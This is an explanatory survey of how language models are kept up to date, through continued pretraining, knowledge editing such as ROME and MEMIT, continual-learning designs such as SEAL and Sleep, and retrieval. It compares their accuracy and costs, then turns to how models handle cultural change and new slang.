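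The damage is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights reduced the drop much less. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training also reduces false answers. Kaplan and colleagues' models had at most 8 billion weights, so the size of the effect in leading models is uncertain.

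### How often developers refresh their models

Published cutoffs give only a rough idea of how often developers refresh a model's knowledge. A new version may move the cutoff forward by several months or by less than three weeks, as the successive Fable and Astra releases showed. The dates don't show whether a developer started from scratch or continued from an earlier model, or what the update cost.

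Continued pretraining usually starts from the base model, so the developer has to repeat post-training. Öncel and colleagues did this for two of their updated models. The new knowledge survived fine-tuning on example conversations. Training on people's preferences between answers then strengthened it in OLMo 2 7B and slightly weakened it in Llama 3.1 8B.

The old and updated versions used the same post-training data, which made the comparison fair. A developer who did the same with a commercial product would combine newer facts with the manners and judgements of older examples. Updating the manners and judgements too requires new conversations and new ratings from people, which a web crawl cannot supply.

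Marek and colleagues note that fine-tuning can affect a model's safety behaviour as well as its skills, so safety test results for the old weights may not hold for the new ones. The 13 general tests in Öncel and colleagues' study cover reasoning and knowledge, not safety. Their results favour short, frequent updates, but if each update requires new post-training and new safety tests, a developer has good reason to make fewer, larger ones.

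## Editing single facts and designing models that keep learning

Knowledge editing changes only selected weights in a model, whereas further training can alter weights throughout it, even when the developer only wants to correct one answer. More ambitious research aims to build models that keep learning after release, rather than only at scheduled updates.

### How ROME changes one fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In the first run they recorded all the model's internal numbers. In the second they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which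 made "Seattle" less likely. In the third they kept the noise but restored the recorded numbers at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" became likely again, that layer and token mattered for recall.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the numbers at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward steps rather than attention. The model therefore seems to retrieve the fact as it finishes processing the name.

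ROME changes one matrix, W, in one of the middle feed-forward layers. It treats W as a memory that turns a key (the numbers representing a subject) into a value (what the model recalls about that subject). To give Adobe a new chief executive, the software would take three steps:

1. It runs the model on "Adobe" after 50 random openings and averages the numbers that enter W at the end of the name. This average is the key, k\*.
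2. It searches for an output of W that makes the model complete "Adobe's chief executive is" with "Anil Chakravarthy", while changing its continuation of "Adobe is a" as little as possible. This output is the value, v\*.
3. It changes W so that k\* produces v\*.

The formula for the last step is:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the output the developer wants and the output W gives now. C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse steers the change away from directions that many other keys share. The new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*.

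The edit also affects other keys that overlap with k\*. In the simplest case, where C has no effect and k\* has length 1, a company whose key overlaps with Adobe's by 0.3 receives 30% of the correction. Kaplan and colleagues found similar interference in fine-tuning.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, which the model could not already have learned as facts. One was that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine. Across 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the true one in essentially every case, and for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. With ordinary fine-tuning of one layer instead of ROME, that figure fell to 40.4%. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later applied the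 same update to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction. Meng and colleagues intended it as a tool for studying memory rather than for maintaining a product.

### Thousands of edits at once

MEMIT extends the method to long lists of facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced ROME's exact match with a compromise. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that gives the smallest total squared error over the old memories and the new ones together:

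Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, and R contains the gap between the wanted and current output for each fact. C₀ represents the old keys, scaled by a number that sets how strongly to protect them.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, so that each matrix needs only a modest edit. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. The first closes a sixth of the gap, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest.

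The table shows results for GPT-J after 10,000 false facts were edited into it. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last shows how often it still gave the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects.

| Method | Original wording | Reworded | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
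| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

With ROME, the model's performance began to fall at 32 edits, and after 10,000 it chose between old and new answers no better than chance. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to make all 10,000 edits, although much of that work could run in parallel.

MEMIT still needs facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an answer, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" require two separate edits. Meng and colleagues also note that their approach doesn't cover linguistic or procedural knowledge.

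### Ripple effects

Suppose a model trained on text up to 2024 names Joe Biden as president of the United States, and a developer edits the answer to Donald Trump, who took office in January 2025. The model's answers about the First Lady and the president's party should change as well, but its answer about the capital should not. If the edit affects only the answer about the president, the model may still name Jill Biden as First Lady.

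Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. Applied to the presidency, its main tests would look like this:

| Question after the edit | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the First Lady? | Melania Trump | A fact that follows from the new one |
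| Which party does the president belong to? | Republican | Combining the new fact with knowledge about Trump |
| Who is president of the country that contains the Grand Canyon? | Donald Trump | Reaching the new fact through another subject |
| Who is president of the USA? | Donald Trump | Another name for the same subject |
| What is the capital of the United States? | Washington | A fact that should stay the same |

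The benchmark also checks that adding one right answer, such as a newly discovered sibling, doesn't remove the others.

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND (in which a second network calculates the weight changes) on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. They counted only edits that had worked and questions for which the model already knew the necessary facts. Even so, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Popular subjects were especially difficult because more facts depend on them. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

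When an edit failed to spread, the model often gave something other than the old answer. In a sample of ROME's failures on the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, the model gave the old answer 20.5% of the time, something like "unknown" 45% of the time, and another wrong answer or unrelated text the rest of the time. In the presidency example, the edited model might therefore answer "unknown" when asked who the First Lady is.

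Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better. Cohen and colleagues began each question with "Imagine that", followed by the fact, and on LLaMA this beat ROME by an average of 29 points.

Newer editing methods have not solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods, including MEMIT, on 100 edits about popular subjects. All three scored zero on questions that reached the edited fact through another subject, like the Grand Canyon question.

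Making an edit update related facts can also conflict with keeping it from changing others. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods updated about 63% of the related facts that should have changed and disturbed about 65% of those that should have stayed the same. Damage was more common where the facts to preserve lay close together in the model's internal representation.

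One remedy is to work out the consequences beforehand and edit them too. *ChainEdit* (2025) does this with logical rules. Huang and colleagues also plan the related changes together, and their system rejects an edit if the plan looks unreliable. On Llama 3 8B, the system got 72.1% of logical consequences right, compared with 63.1% for the best rival, but it carried out slightly fewer of the requested edits. The approach depends on a list of what should change, which is fairly easy to write for a change of president but much harder for a shift in what people consider polite.

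### Half a million real edits

Most editing experiments use invented facts and short lists. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger test, WikiBigEdit, built from changes that volunteers made to Wikidata between February and July 2024. It contains 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches. Many concern old facts that volunteers had only just added, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor, so the benchmark covers gaps in knowledge as well as news.

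Thede and colleagues used five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In detailed results for Llama 2 7B, ROME and MEMIT made the model collapse within the first few hundred updates. MEMIT's earlier success with 10,000 facts came from a test that inserted them all in one batch. With real news, each new edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already disturbed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had found a similar decline when MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, though MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

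Thede and colleagues also tested WISE, a method designed for long sequences of edits. It keeps the original weights and stores adapted copies of weight matrices, which the system can use when it answers a question. This prevented a collapse, but the benefit shrank steadily, and within 10,000 updates accuracy had returned to its level before any editing.

Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA worked for longer, learning new facts fairly well for about the first 100,000 updates before accuracy fell to the starting level or below. Blending the adapter's weights with their earlier values after each batch slowed learning at first but kept accuracy steadier over the full sequence. With this blending, LoRA did better than all the specialised editors.

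Retrieval did best. It answered the original questions almost perfectly, reworded versions correctly 79% of the time, and versions in the style of characters such as a pirate or a detective 66% of the time. It at most doubled the time needed to answer. But the test favoured retrieval, because the datastore contained the same questions and answers the researchers had used as edits.

Questions that combined two facts remained difficult. For example, to name the company that makes the product podcasts are named after, a model needs to know that the name comes from the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so similarity search has little to match. The system found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even when it did, the models often failed to combine them.

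### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

The studies of continued pretraining showed that a model learns a document better from many rewritten versions than from the original alone. SEAL ("self-adapting LLMs") trains the model to write useful versions itself. *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, an article from MIT EECS, where researchers developed SEAL, compares these versions to a student's study sheets.

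Given a passage, the model writes several "self-edits", which restate the content and spell out its implications. It can also choose some training settings, such as the learning rate. The system updates a separate copy of the model with each self-edit and tests the copy on questions about the passage. Reinforcement learning then rewards the self-edits that improve the score, making the model more likely to write similar ones. Finally, the model updates its weights using the best self-edit.

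This raised accuracy on questions about the passages by nearly 15 points. But the method takes a lot of compute because it fine-tunes a copy of the model for every candidate, and repeated updates gradually weakened performance on earlier tasks, another case of catastrophic forgetting. The reward also requires a test with known answers, which is hard to write for a social norm.

### Nested Learning: parts that learn at different speeds

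Nested Learning addresses forgetting by changing the design of the network. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), a Google Research article, describes a standard transformer as having only two kinds of memory: the temporary context that attention handles and the fixed knowledge in the feed-forward layers. The proposed design adds memories that change at speeds between these two.

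It does this with a chain of feed-forward blocks, each of which updates on its own schedule. One block might update after every 1,000 steps and the next after every 10,000. For a block that updates every C steps, the rule is:

new weights = old weights − the sum of the corrections from the last C steps

One design for a model that keeps learning divides its weights into blocks that update at different rates. Each block's weights stay the same between its updates. Fast blocks can absorb recent material, while slow ones change less often and hold older knowledge. Ordinary training also adjusts weights in steps, but in this design some blocks keep updating while the model is in use.

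Behrouz and Mirrokni built an experimental model called Hope on this principle. It predicted text and answered common-sense questions better than a standard transformer and several newer designs. It also did well at finding a number or word that researchers had hidden in a long text. But that task only tests memory within one long input, so it doesn't show that a model could take in a year of news and still remember the year before.

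### The Sleep framework

Even a slow block eventually has to make room for new material. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) add periods in which the model stops taking in new text and reorganises what it has recently learned. The title refers to the role of sleep in human memory.

The first phase is consolidation, which copies knowledge from a fast block into newly activated weights in a slower one. It works as follows:

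1. The system calculates the next update to the fast block but doesn't apply it yet. The current model, which still has the recent knowledge, acts as the teacher.
2. A second version, the student, has the updated fast block and a small set of newly activated weights in the slower block. Training adjusts only these new weights, so that the student's predictions match the teacher's on text the two have generated.
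3. Reinforcement learning then rewards the student for continuing the teacher's texts with similar meaning and wording.
4. The system applies the postponed update, clears temporary weights from the fast block and keeps the new ones in the slower block.

The older weights in the slower block stay frozen during this process, so the new knowledge doesn't overwrite them. But the model uses more of its capacity with each period of sleep.

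The second phase, "dreaming", builds on SEAL. The model writes practice texts about the new material, sometimes drawing on an unrelated part of its network to encourage unfamiliar combinations. The system selects promising texts, trains separate copies of the model on them and rewards the texts that improve performance.

Behrouz and colleagues tested the whole process on passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions based on Wikipedia. They used the same base model as the SEAL experiments and had it answer the questions without seeing the passage. The table gives accuracy after the model learned one passage at a time or 200 together.

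| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep, four levels, without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain over the base model came from dreaming. Sleep beat SEAL by only two or three points, and some of that could be chance, since the 200-passage test had 974 questions. The model still got more than half the questions wrong. The test measured whether it could add facts, but not whether a new fact replaced an old one. Since consolidation protects older weights, the model might well keep Narayen's name alongside Chakravarthy's.

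A second, much smaller comparison with SEAL used eight visual pattern puzzles, with five attempts at each. Llama 3.2 1B succeeded in 32 of the 40 attempts (80%) with Sleep and 29 (72.5%) with SEAL.

Behrouz and colleagues tested consolidation without dreaming on continual learning, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. The models had to sort texts, such as customers' questions to a bank, into categories that arrived in stages. Across three datasets, Hope with consolidation was more accurate than Hope without it. It was also more accurate than an older method that protects important weights, a system with a separate external learner, and learning from examples in the prompt.

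A translation test was closer to learning a new way of speaking. Models received material in Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from their pretraining, and had to translate into English. When they learned the languages one after the other, models that relied only on the prompt lost much of what they had gained, while Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. This is encouraging for language change, but a new language doesn't contradict an old one the way a familiar word's new meaning contradicts its old meaning.

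### Shared weights and product memory

None of these studies reports a large commercial model that learns from use by updating its shared weights. Behrouz and colleagues still describe language models as "largely static after their initial deployment", and Adam Zweiger, one of SEAL's developers, told MIT EECS that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off". Companies don't disclose everything about their training, so some may be trying such methods privately, but their published cutoffs are consistent with weights that stay fixed between releases.

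Many assistants have a memory feature, which usually works by storing text. If a user mentions being vegetarian, the software may save a note such as "The user is vegetarian" and copy it into the context window of later conversations. This is a form of retrieval from a personal datastore, so the weights don't change, and deleting the note removes the information from future prompts.

An update to shared weights would affect everyone who uses the model. It could spread a useful correction quickly, but it could also spread one user's mistake or private information, which nobody could remove by deleting a single note. A saved note can handle some personal conventions, such as "Leave the full stop off short messages". It records how one person wants the assistant to write, which may be quite different from how most people their age now write.

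## Retrieval and weight updates tested on the same questions

Studies that each test one method use different models and questions, so comparing their scores doesn't show which method works best. Liu and colleagues tested retrieval, fine-tuning and knowledge editing on the same new facts with the same questions.

### Twenty-two months of dated events

The test covers 513 facts from January 2024 to October 2025, in ten fields including politics, company leadership, sport and product releases. A language model extracted each fact from Wikipedia as a dated statement, such as "World's richest person, held by, Jeff Bezos, 5 March 2024". Most subjects have three to seven statements, so the test follows them through several changes.

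Language models drafted most of the questions, and people checked them. There are five kinds:

- **Older facts** (111 questions), such as who was the world's richest person in March 2014.
- **One recent fact** (513), such as who held the title on 20 August 2025.
- **Several dates** (218), such as everyone who held it during 2024.
- **Several subjects** (59), such as which company's rising share price cost Elon Musk the title on 10 September 2025.
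- **General questions** (817) from TruthfulQA, an existing test of common misconceptions, which the new facts don't affect.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. All three date from 2024 and have cutoffs in 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The researchers updated only Llama's weights. For retrieval, they put the 513 statements in a datastore. In "repeated search", the model could write new queries after reading the first results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

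| Method | Older facts | One recent fact | Several dates | Several subjects | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | |
| Unaided | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 46 |
| ROME | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 43 |
| WISE | 47 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Ordinary RAG | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 | 45 |
| Repeated search | 6 | 65 | 47 | 32 | 48 |
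| Event timeline | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 | 51 |
| **GPT-4o** | | | | | |
| Unaided | 61 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 67 |
| Ordinary RAG | 10 | 87 | 50 | 25 | 65 |
| Repeated search | 7 | 93 | 56 | 46 | 70 |
| Event timeline | 64 | 96 | 67 | 71 | 71 |

ROME and MEMIT left Llama worse at recent facts than it had been with no update. WISE did little harm but added almost no new knowledge. One reason is that these editors store a single current answer, while the questions are about particular dates. After editing with WISE, the model named Elon Musk as the world's richest person on all five dates the researchers checked, but this was correct for only two of them.

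LoRA came within nine points of ordinary RAG on single recent facts but scored far below it on questions about several dates. The fine-tuned model had learned many of the individual statements but could rarely list everyone who held a title during a year. The marking made this harder still because answers had to match the reference exactly, so a list missing one name scored zero.

Parts of the design favoured retrieval. The researchers based each question on a single statement of a recent fact, and the datastore contained that statement. They also ran LoRA at rank 8, whereas Öncel and colleagues needed much higher ranks to come close to full training on recent news. A more thorough fine-tuning run might have narrowed the gap.

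### Why both methods lost older facts

Fine-tuning and ordinary RAG both made the models worse at answering questions about the years before 2024, but for different reasons. Fine-tuning with LoRA changed Llama's effective weights. Its correct answers to the 111 older questions fell from 51 to 39, and its score on the general questions fell by five points. These losses are consistent with catastrophic forgetting.

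With ordinary RAG, GPT-4o's correct answers to the older questions fell from 68 to 11, even though its weights hadn't changed. The datastore contained nothing dated before 2024. A similarity search returns the closest matches, however poor they are, so a question about the richest person in March 2014 would retrieve statements about who was richest in 2024 and 2025. The prompt included an instruction to answer using only the retrieved statements. A model that follows this instruction can't give the right answer, Bill Gates, even if it could have done so from memory.

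GPT-4o's score on the general questions barely changed, probably because those questions list the possible answers and the model could pick one without a supporting statement.

The collapse therefore comes from this combination of datastore and prompt, and it would disappear if the developer switched retrieval off. A datastore that went back to 2014 would have supplied many of the missing answers. A prompt that let the model use its memory might have done so too, but developers have a good reason to forbid that, because outdated answers come from memory. A company that indexes only its latest announcements could easily have the same problem.

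### How the event timeline works

Liu and colleagues designed a retrieval system called Chronos to fix this. It arranges the evidence as a timeline before the model answers. For the question about the share price that cost Musk his title, it worked as follows:

1. The model picked out the subjects of the question (Elon Musk, the world's richest person and a company's shares) and the date, 10 September 2025.
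2. The software searched for each subject separately, favouring statements close to that date. It found that Larry Ellison held the title on 10 September and that Oracle's share price reached $328 the same day.
3. The software sorted the statements by date.
4. The model could add relevant older events from memory, written as dated statements. It added none here, because the question concerned only 2025.
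5. The model looked for gaps, which it could fill with another search or from memory. It added that Ellison co-founded Oracle in 1977.
6. The software linked statements about the same subject, so that the model could read both the full timeline and the history of each subject. The model then answered "Oracle".

Step 4 repairs the loss of older facts. When the researchers removed it, GPT-4o's score on questions about older facts fell from 64% to 6%, while its scores on recent facts rose by one or two points. With step 4, the final prompt still restricted the model to the evidence on the timeline, but the timeline also included what the model had recalled.

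Chronos therefore combines retrieval with parametric knowledge. On older facts, it mostly restored what GPT-4o could already do, with 71 correct answers compared with 68 unaided. It helped more on questions about several subjects, answering 42 of 59 correctly, compared with 27 for repeated search. Linking statements by subject was especially useful, as the score fell from 71% to 51% without those links.

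The method needs at least four calls to the model for each question, and a false memory would look like any other dated fact in the timeline. The same team wrote both the test and the system that did best on it, so results on another team's questions would be more convincing.

### Whether better training can catch up

Earlier comparisons also favoured retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tested models of 7 billion weights on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 10,000 multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts, about events of 2024. Both studies included Mistral 7B and offered four possible answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%.

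| Method with Mistral 7B | Events of 2023 | Multi-hop, events of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 48% | 28% |
| Trained on the articles | 50% | 32% |
| Trained on articles and paraphrases | 59% | not tested |
| Trained on questions and answers | not tested | 81% |
| RAG | 88% | 65% |

Much of the gain from training probably came from practice at the task, although the 81% appears to show training beating retrieval and the study's two Llama 2 models scored even higher, at 83% and 88%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same passages, so some training and test questions may have covered the same facts. The researchers also added a final layer trained to choose among the answer options. Scores rose by a similar amount on science questions, even though the models could have seen much of that material in pretraining. Yang and colleagues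 acknowledge that training on questions and answers can mix learning facts with learning the pattern of a test.

The result for plain articles may understate what training can do, because the LoRA adapters changed only some of the attention matrices. The study of invented place names found that training attention layers alone taught a model almost no new facts.

The multi-hop questions were also relatively easy for a search system because each came from a single 200-token passage, so one search could return everything needed. In Liu and colleagues' test, ordinary RAG scored only 17–25% on questions whose facts were in separate statements.

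The gap narrows when the training text is better. Abonizio and colleagues tested both methods on 468 questions about recent news. Training on many rewritten versions of each article, including questions and answers, came close to retrieving whole articles. Without the questions and answers, training came close to retrieving five 512-token passages, which did noticeably worse than retrieving the single best article. Retrieval had an advantage because the right article was easy to find among only 117, and it would lose that advantage in a large collection.

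Retrieval also lowered accuracy on seven unrelated tests in that study. The researchers put the closest news passages in front of each question, and accuracy fell more than it did with nearly all the training methods. The irrelevant text seems to have distracted the model. A system that searches only when a question needs it should avoid most of this drop.

Two further results suggest that training can come close to retrieval, or surpass it, given enough text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares EntiGraph, which writes new passages about the connections in a set of documents, with retrieval from the same documents. Training on the new passages gave more than 80% of the improvement from retrieval. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) trained a model of 8 billion weights on up to 700 million generated tokens, mixing documents with questions and answers. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant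 amount each time the amount of text doubled, and eventually passed RAG's.

### Retrieval as access to known text

A datastore can help even when it contains nothing new to the model. Singh and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They tested the models on nine sets of questions with datastores of different sizes, supplying five passages for each question. They mainly measured the probability a model gave to the right answer.

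Most of the benefit came from fairly small datastores. With one datastore token per model weight, the median gain was 91% of the largest gain the researchers observed. For a model with 1 billion weights, increasing the datastore from 1 billion tokens to 20 billion would therefore add little.

When the datastore reused training text, 72–92% of the gain remained. The researchers call this the "access benefit". The extra gain from text held back from training is the "novelty premium", which generally approached zero as models trained on more text per weight. A datastore meant to supply news can therefore also improve answers about the past if it includes documents from the past.

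New text may still be important for keeping a model current, despite this finding. The held-back text came from the same web collection as the training text, so it was unfamiliar to the models but no more recent. Going back over the training data would not help a model trained before September 2026 answer a question about Adobe's new chief executive.

Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer most in smaller models with less training, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in larger models with more training. A small model may give the right option a much higher probability than before and still rank another one first. Leading models are far larger than any in the study and train on far more text per weight, so the exact percentages may not apply to them.

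### Costs and practical differences

Accuracy is only one reason to choose a method, so the table compares the three on other points that matter to developers or users.

| | Retrieval | Further training | Knowledge editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an update | Low: index the document | High: generate text, train and test again | Low for one fact, but damage builds up |
| Cost of each question | A search and more text to read | Nothing extra | Usually nothing extra |
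| Delay | Until the software indexes the document | Often months for commercial models | Seconds to hours |
| Citing a source | Can link to the page | No reliable link to a source | No link in the weights |
| Removing a fact | Delete the document | Retrain, or remove a separate adapter | Make another edit |
| Knowledge the question doesn't call up | Only if something triggers a search | Can affect any answer | Mostly limited to the edited fact |

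The cost of retrieval grows with the number of questions, while most of the cost of training comes before the first one. Singh and colleagues use simple approximations to compare them:

- training ≈ 6 × weights × tokens
- indexing ≈ 2 × weights of the embedding model × tokens

The results are numbers of arithmetic operations. By a similar rule, having a model read text takes about 2 × weights × tokens.

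By these rules, training the 8-billion-weight model in the EntiGraph experiment on 455 million generated tokens would take roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Indexing the original 1.3 million tokens with an embedding model of the same size would take roughly 2.1 × 10¹⁶, about a thousand times fewer.

Reading five passages of 900 tokens would then add about 7 × 10¹³ operations to each question. At that rate, retrieval would use less total compute than training for roughly the first 300,000 questions. Including the compute used to generate the training text would raise that number. Training could make sense for a popular handbook that rarely changes, but a news story may be out of date before enough people have asked about it.

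Storage adds little by comparison. In Singh and colleagues' set-up, the index for 20 billion tokens needed about 4 gigabytes, and the text itself needed up to 80. Embedding the text for the largest datastore took about 12 times as much computation as training the model with 30 million weights, but only about a quarter as much as training the one with 3 billion.

Users can check an answer against a cited source, but knowledge stored in a model's weights comes without a citation. A developer can keep a list of the facts added by editing, but the model's answers may not match that list.

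Deletion is also simpler in a datastore, because removing a LoRA adapter to delete one fact removes everything else the adapter learned. But if a document deleted from the datastore was also in the model's training text, the model may still be able to produce its facts from the weights.

Weights have a clear advantage when a request doesn't indicate what information is needed. Suppose someone asks an assistant to draft a dinner guest list of software executives. The request doesn't mention Adobe or a change of leadership, so the assistant may write the list from memory and include Narayen as Adobe's chief executive. A model trained on enough recent text would be more likely to name Chakravarthy without a search. Chronos similarly relied on parametric knowledge for the fact that Ellison co-founded Oracle, which neither the question nor the retrieved statements mentioned.

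### When combining the methods helps

A developer can update the datastore and the weights together. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) tested this on questions asked in 2020, with news articles from 2007 to 2020 as the datastore. Adding the new articles to the datastore gave most of the improvement. Retraining the model that wrote the answers improved them further, and monthly fine-tuning also helped one of the two systems. Each monthly update took 95% fewer training steps than full retraining.

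The two updates helped with different questions. For names that appear often in the news, search became less reliable because so many articles mentioned them, but the model had many examples for updating its weights. For rare names, the weights contained little information and search worked better. *Dynamic language understanding* (Gribovskaya, Lazaridou and Kočiský, 2022) reports that adding new articles allows rapid adaptation, but a system built on an outdated model still does worse than one built on a retrained model. These models were very small by current standards, so the size of the benefit today is uncertain.

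Later results conflict on whether training helps a model that already has the right documents. *Continually self-improving AI* reports that training with EntiGraph and then adding retrieval worked better than adding retrieval to the original model, even though the search almost always found the right passage. In Ovadia and colleagues' test on current events, the combination did worse than retrieval alone. Mistral 7B scored 88% with retrieval alone, but 83% with retrieval after training on articles and paraphrases. Llama 2 7B's score fell from 59% to 52%.

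Training quality may explain the difference. EntiGraph produced hundreds of tokens of varied text for each original token, while Ovadia and colleagues used ten paraphrases of each passage. The paraphrase training taught the models relatively little and may have weakened their ability to use a document in the context window. Updated weights also had little to add in the test, because the researchers had written each question from a passage in the datastore.

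Combining retrieval with weight updates is therefore most likely to help when search often misses relevant documents, when answers depend on background that the documents leave out, or when requests don't trigger a search. The training must also preserve the model's ability to read what it retrieves. Öncel and colleagues found that continued pretraining helped more as questions approached the present, where an old model has the least background knowledge. They didn't test the updated models with retrieval, so it is unclear how much of that advantage would remain if both the old and updated models could search.

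## What changes in a culture and how models handle new words

Facts like those in Liu and colleagues' test can be written as dated statements, but most of a culture cannot. A culture includes a population's language, attitudes, norms of conduct, tastes and shared references, such as songs, names and jokes. These parts change at very different speeds, so a model can be up to date on one and years behind on another.

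### How fast each part changes

Languages steadily gain new words. Korean lexicographers publish a list of them every year. In *KoNeoBench*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 1,785 words from the lists for 2020 to 2024, or about 360 a year. The lists draw on newspapers, so they miss slang that never reached the press.

Shared references can change much faster. *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a phrase from a Chinese video site can become known across China within hours or days. Some tastes last for years. Jennifer was the most popular name for newborn girls in the United States every year from 1970 to 1984, but few parents choose it now.

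Norms of conduct often take decades to change. In US government surveys, the share of households that allowed no smoking indoors rose from 43% in 1992–93 to 83% in 2010–11.

Attitudes usually move slowly too. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% in 2022. But attitudes don't all move in one direction. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) traced 40 countries on a two-dimensional map, using answers from about 1999 to 2023 to the World Values Survey, which asks people every few years about matters such as religion, authority and tolerance. Four countries stayed roughly where they were, ten moved steadily in one direction and seven appeared to turn back. The data for the other 19 were too uncertain to classify.

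### Changing minds and changing generations

A population's attitudes can change because individuals change their minds, or because older people die and younger ones with different views reach adulthood, which sociologists call generational replacement. Researchers can separate the two by comparing the answers of people born in the same years across repeated surveys. If support for a practice rises among people born in the 1950s as they age, some of them have probably changed their minds. If support stays level within every birth group but rises overall, the cause is replacement.

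Replacement can only go so fast. Suppose that over ten years 15% of adults die and the same number of young people take their place. If 30% of those who died accepted some practice and 80% of the newcomers do, overall acceptance rises by:

0.15 × (80 − 30) = 7.5 percentage points

At this rate of population turnover, American support for same-sex marriage would have risen by only 15 points a decade even if everyone who died had opposed it and every newcomer supported it. It rose by about 17 points a decade, so many people must have changed their minds.

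Both kinds of change cause problems for a model that learns from accumulated text. When people die or change their minds, the next survey reflects it, but most of their old writing stays on the web. Unless developers give recent text more weight, the training data will tend to lag behind the population.

### Knowing about a culture and being fluent in it

Knowing about a culture means being able to state its norms, such as the one about full stops in short text messages. Fluency means acting on those norms without a reminder. A fluent writer leaves the full stop off a message to a friend, keeps it in a letter to a landlord, and may add it on purpose when annoyed. People can have one ability without the other. A linguist may describe the slang of a city they have never visited, while teenagers who live there use it with ease but can't explain the rules.

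*Far Out* (2026) tested language models on Australian and Indian English slang. Their average accuracy reached 80% when they chose an expression from a list, but they did much worse when they had to produce the expression themselves. They often had the right concept but failed to use the expression from that variety of English.

This is another reason a cultural change is harder to supply than a changed fact. One sentence can correct a model's answer about Adobe, but one sentence about full stops only describes the norm. To write fluently, the model also needs to know who follows the norm, how strongly they feel about it, and when they make exceptions.

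### Culture as a fixed trait

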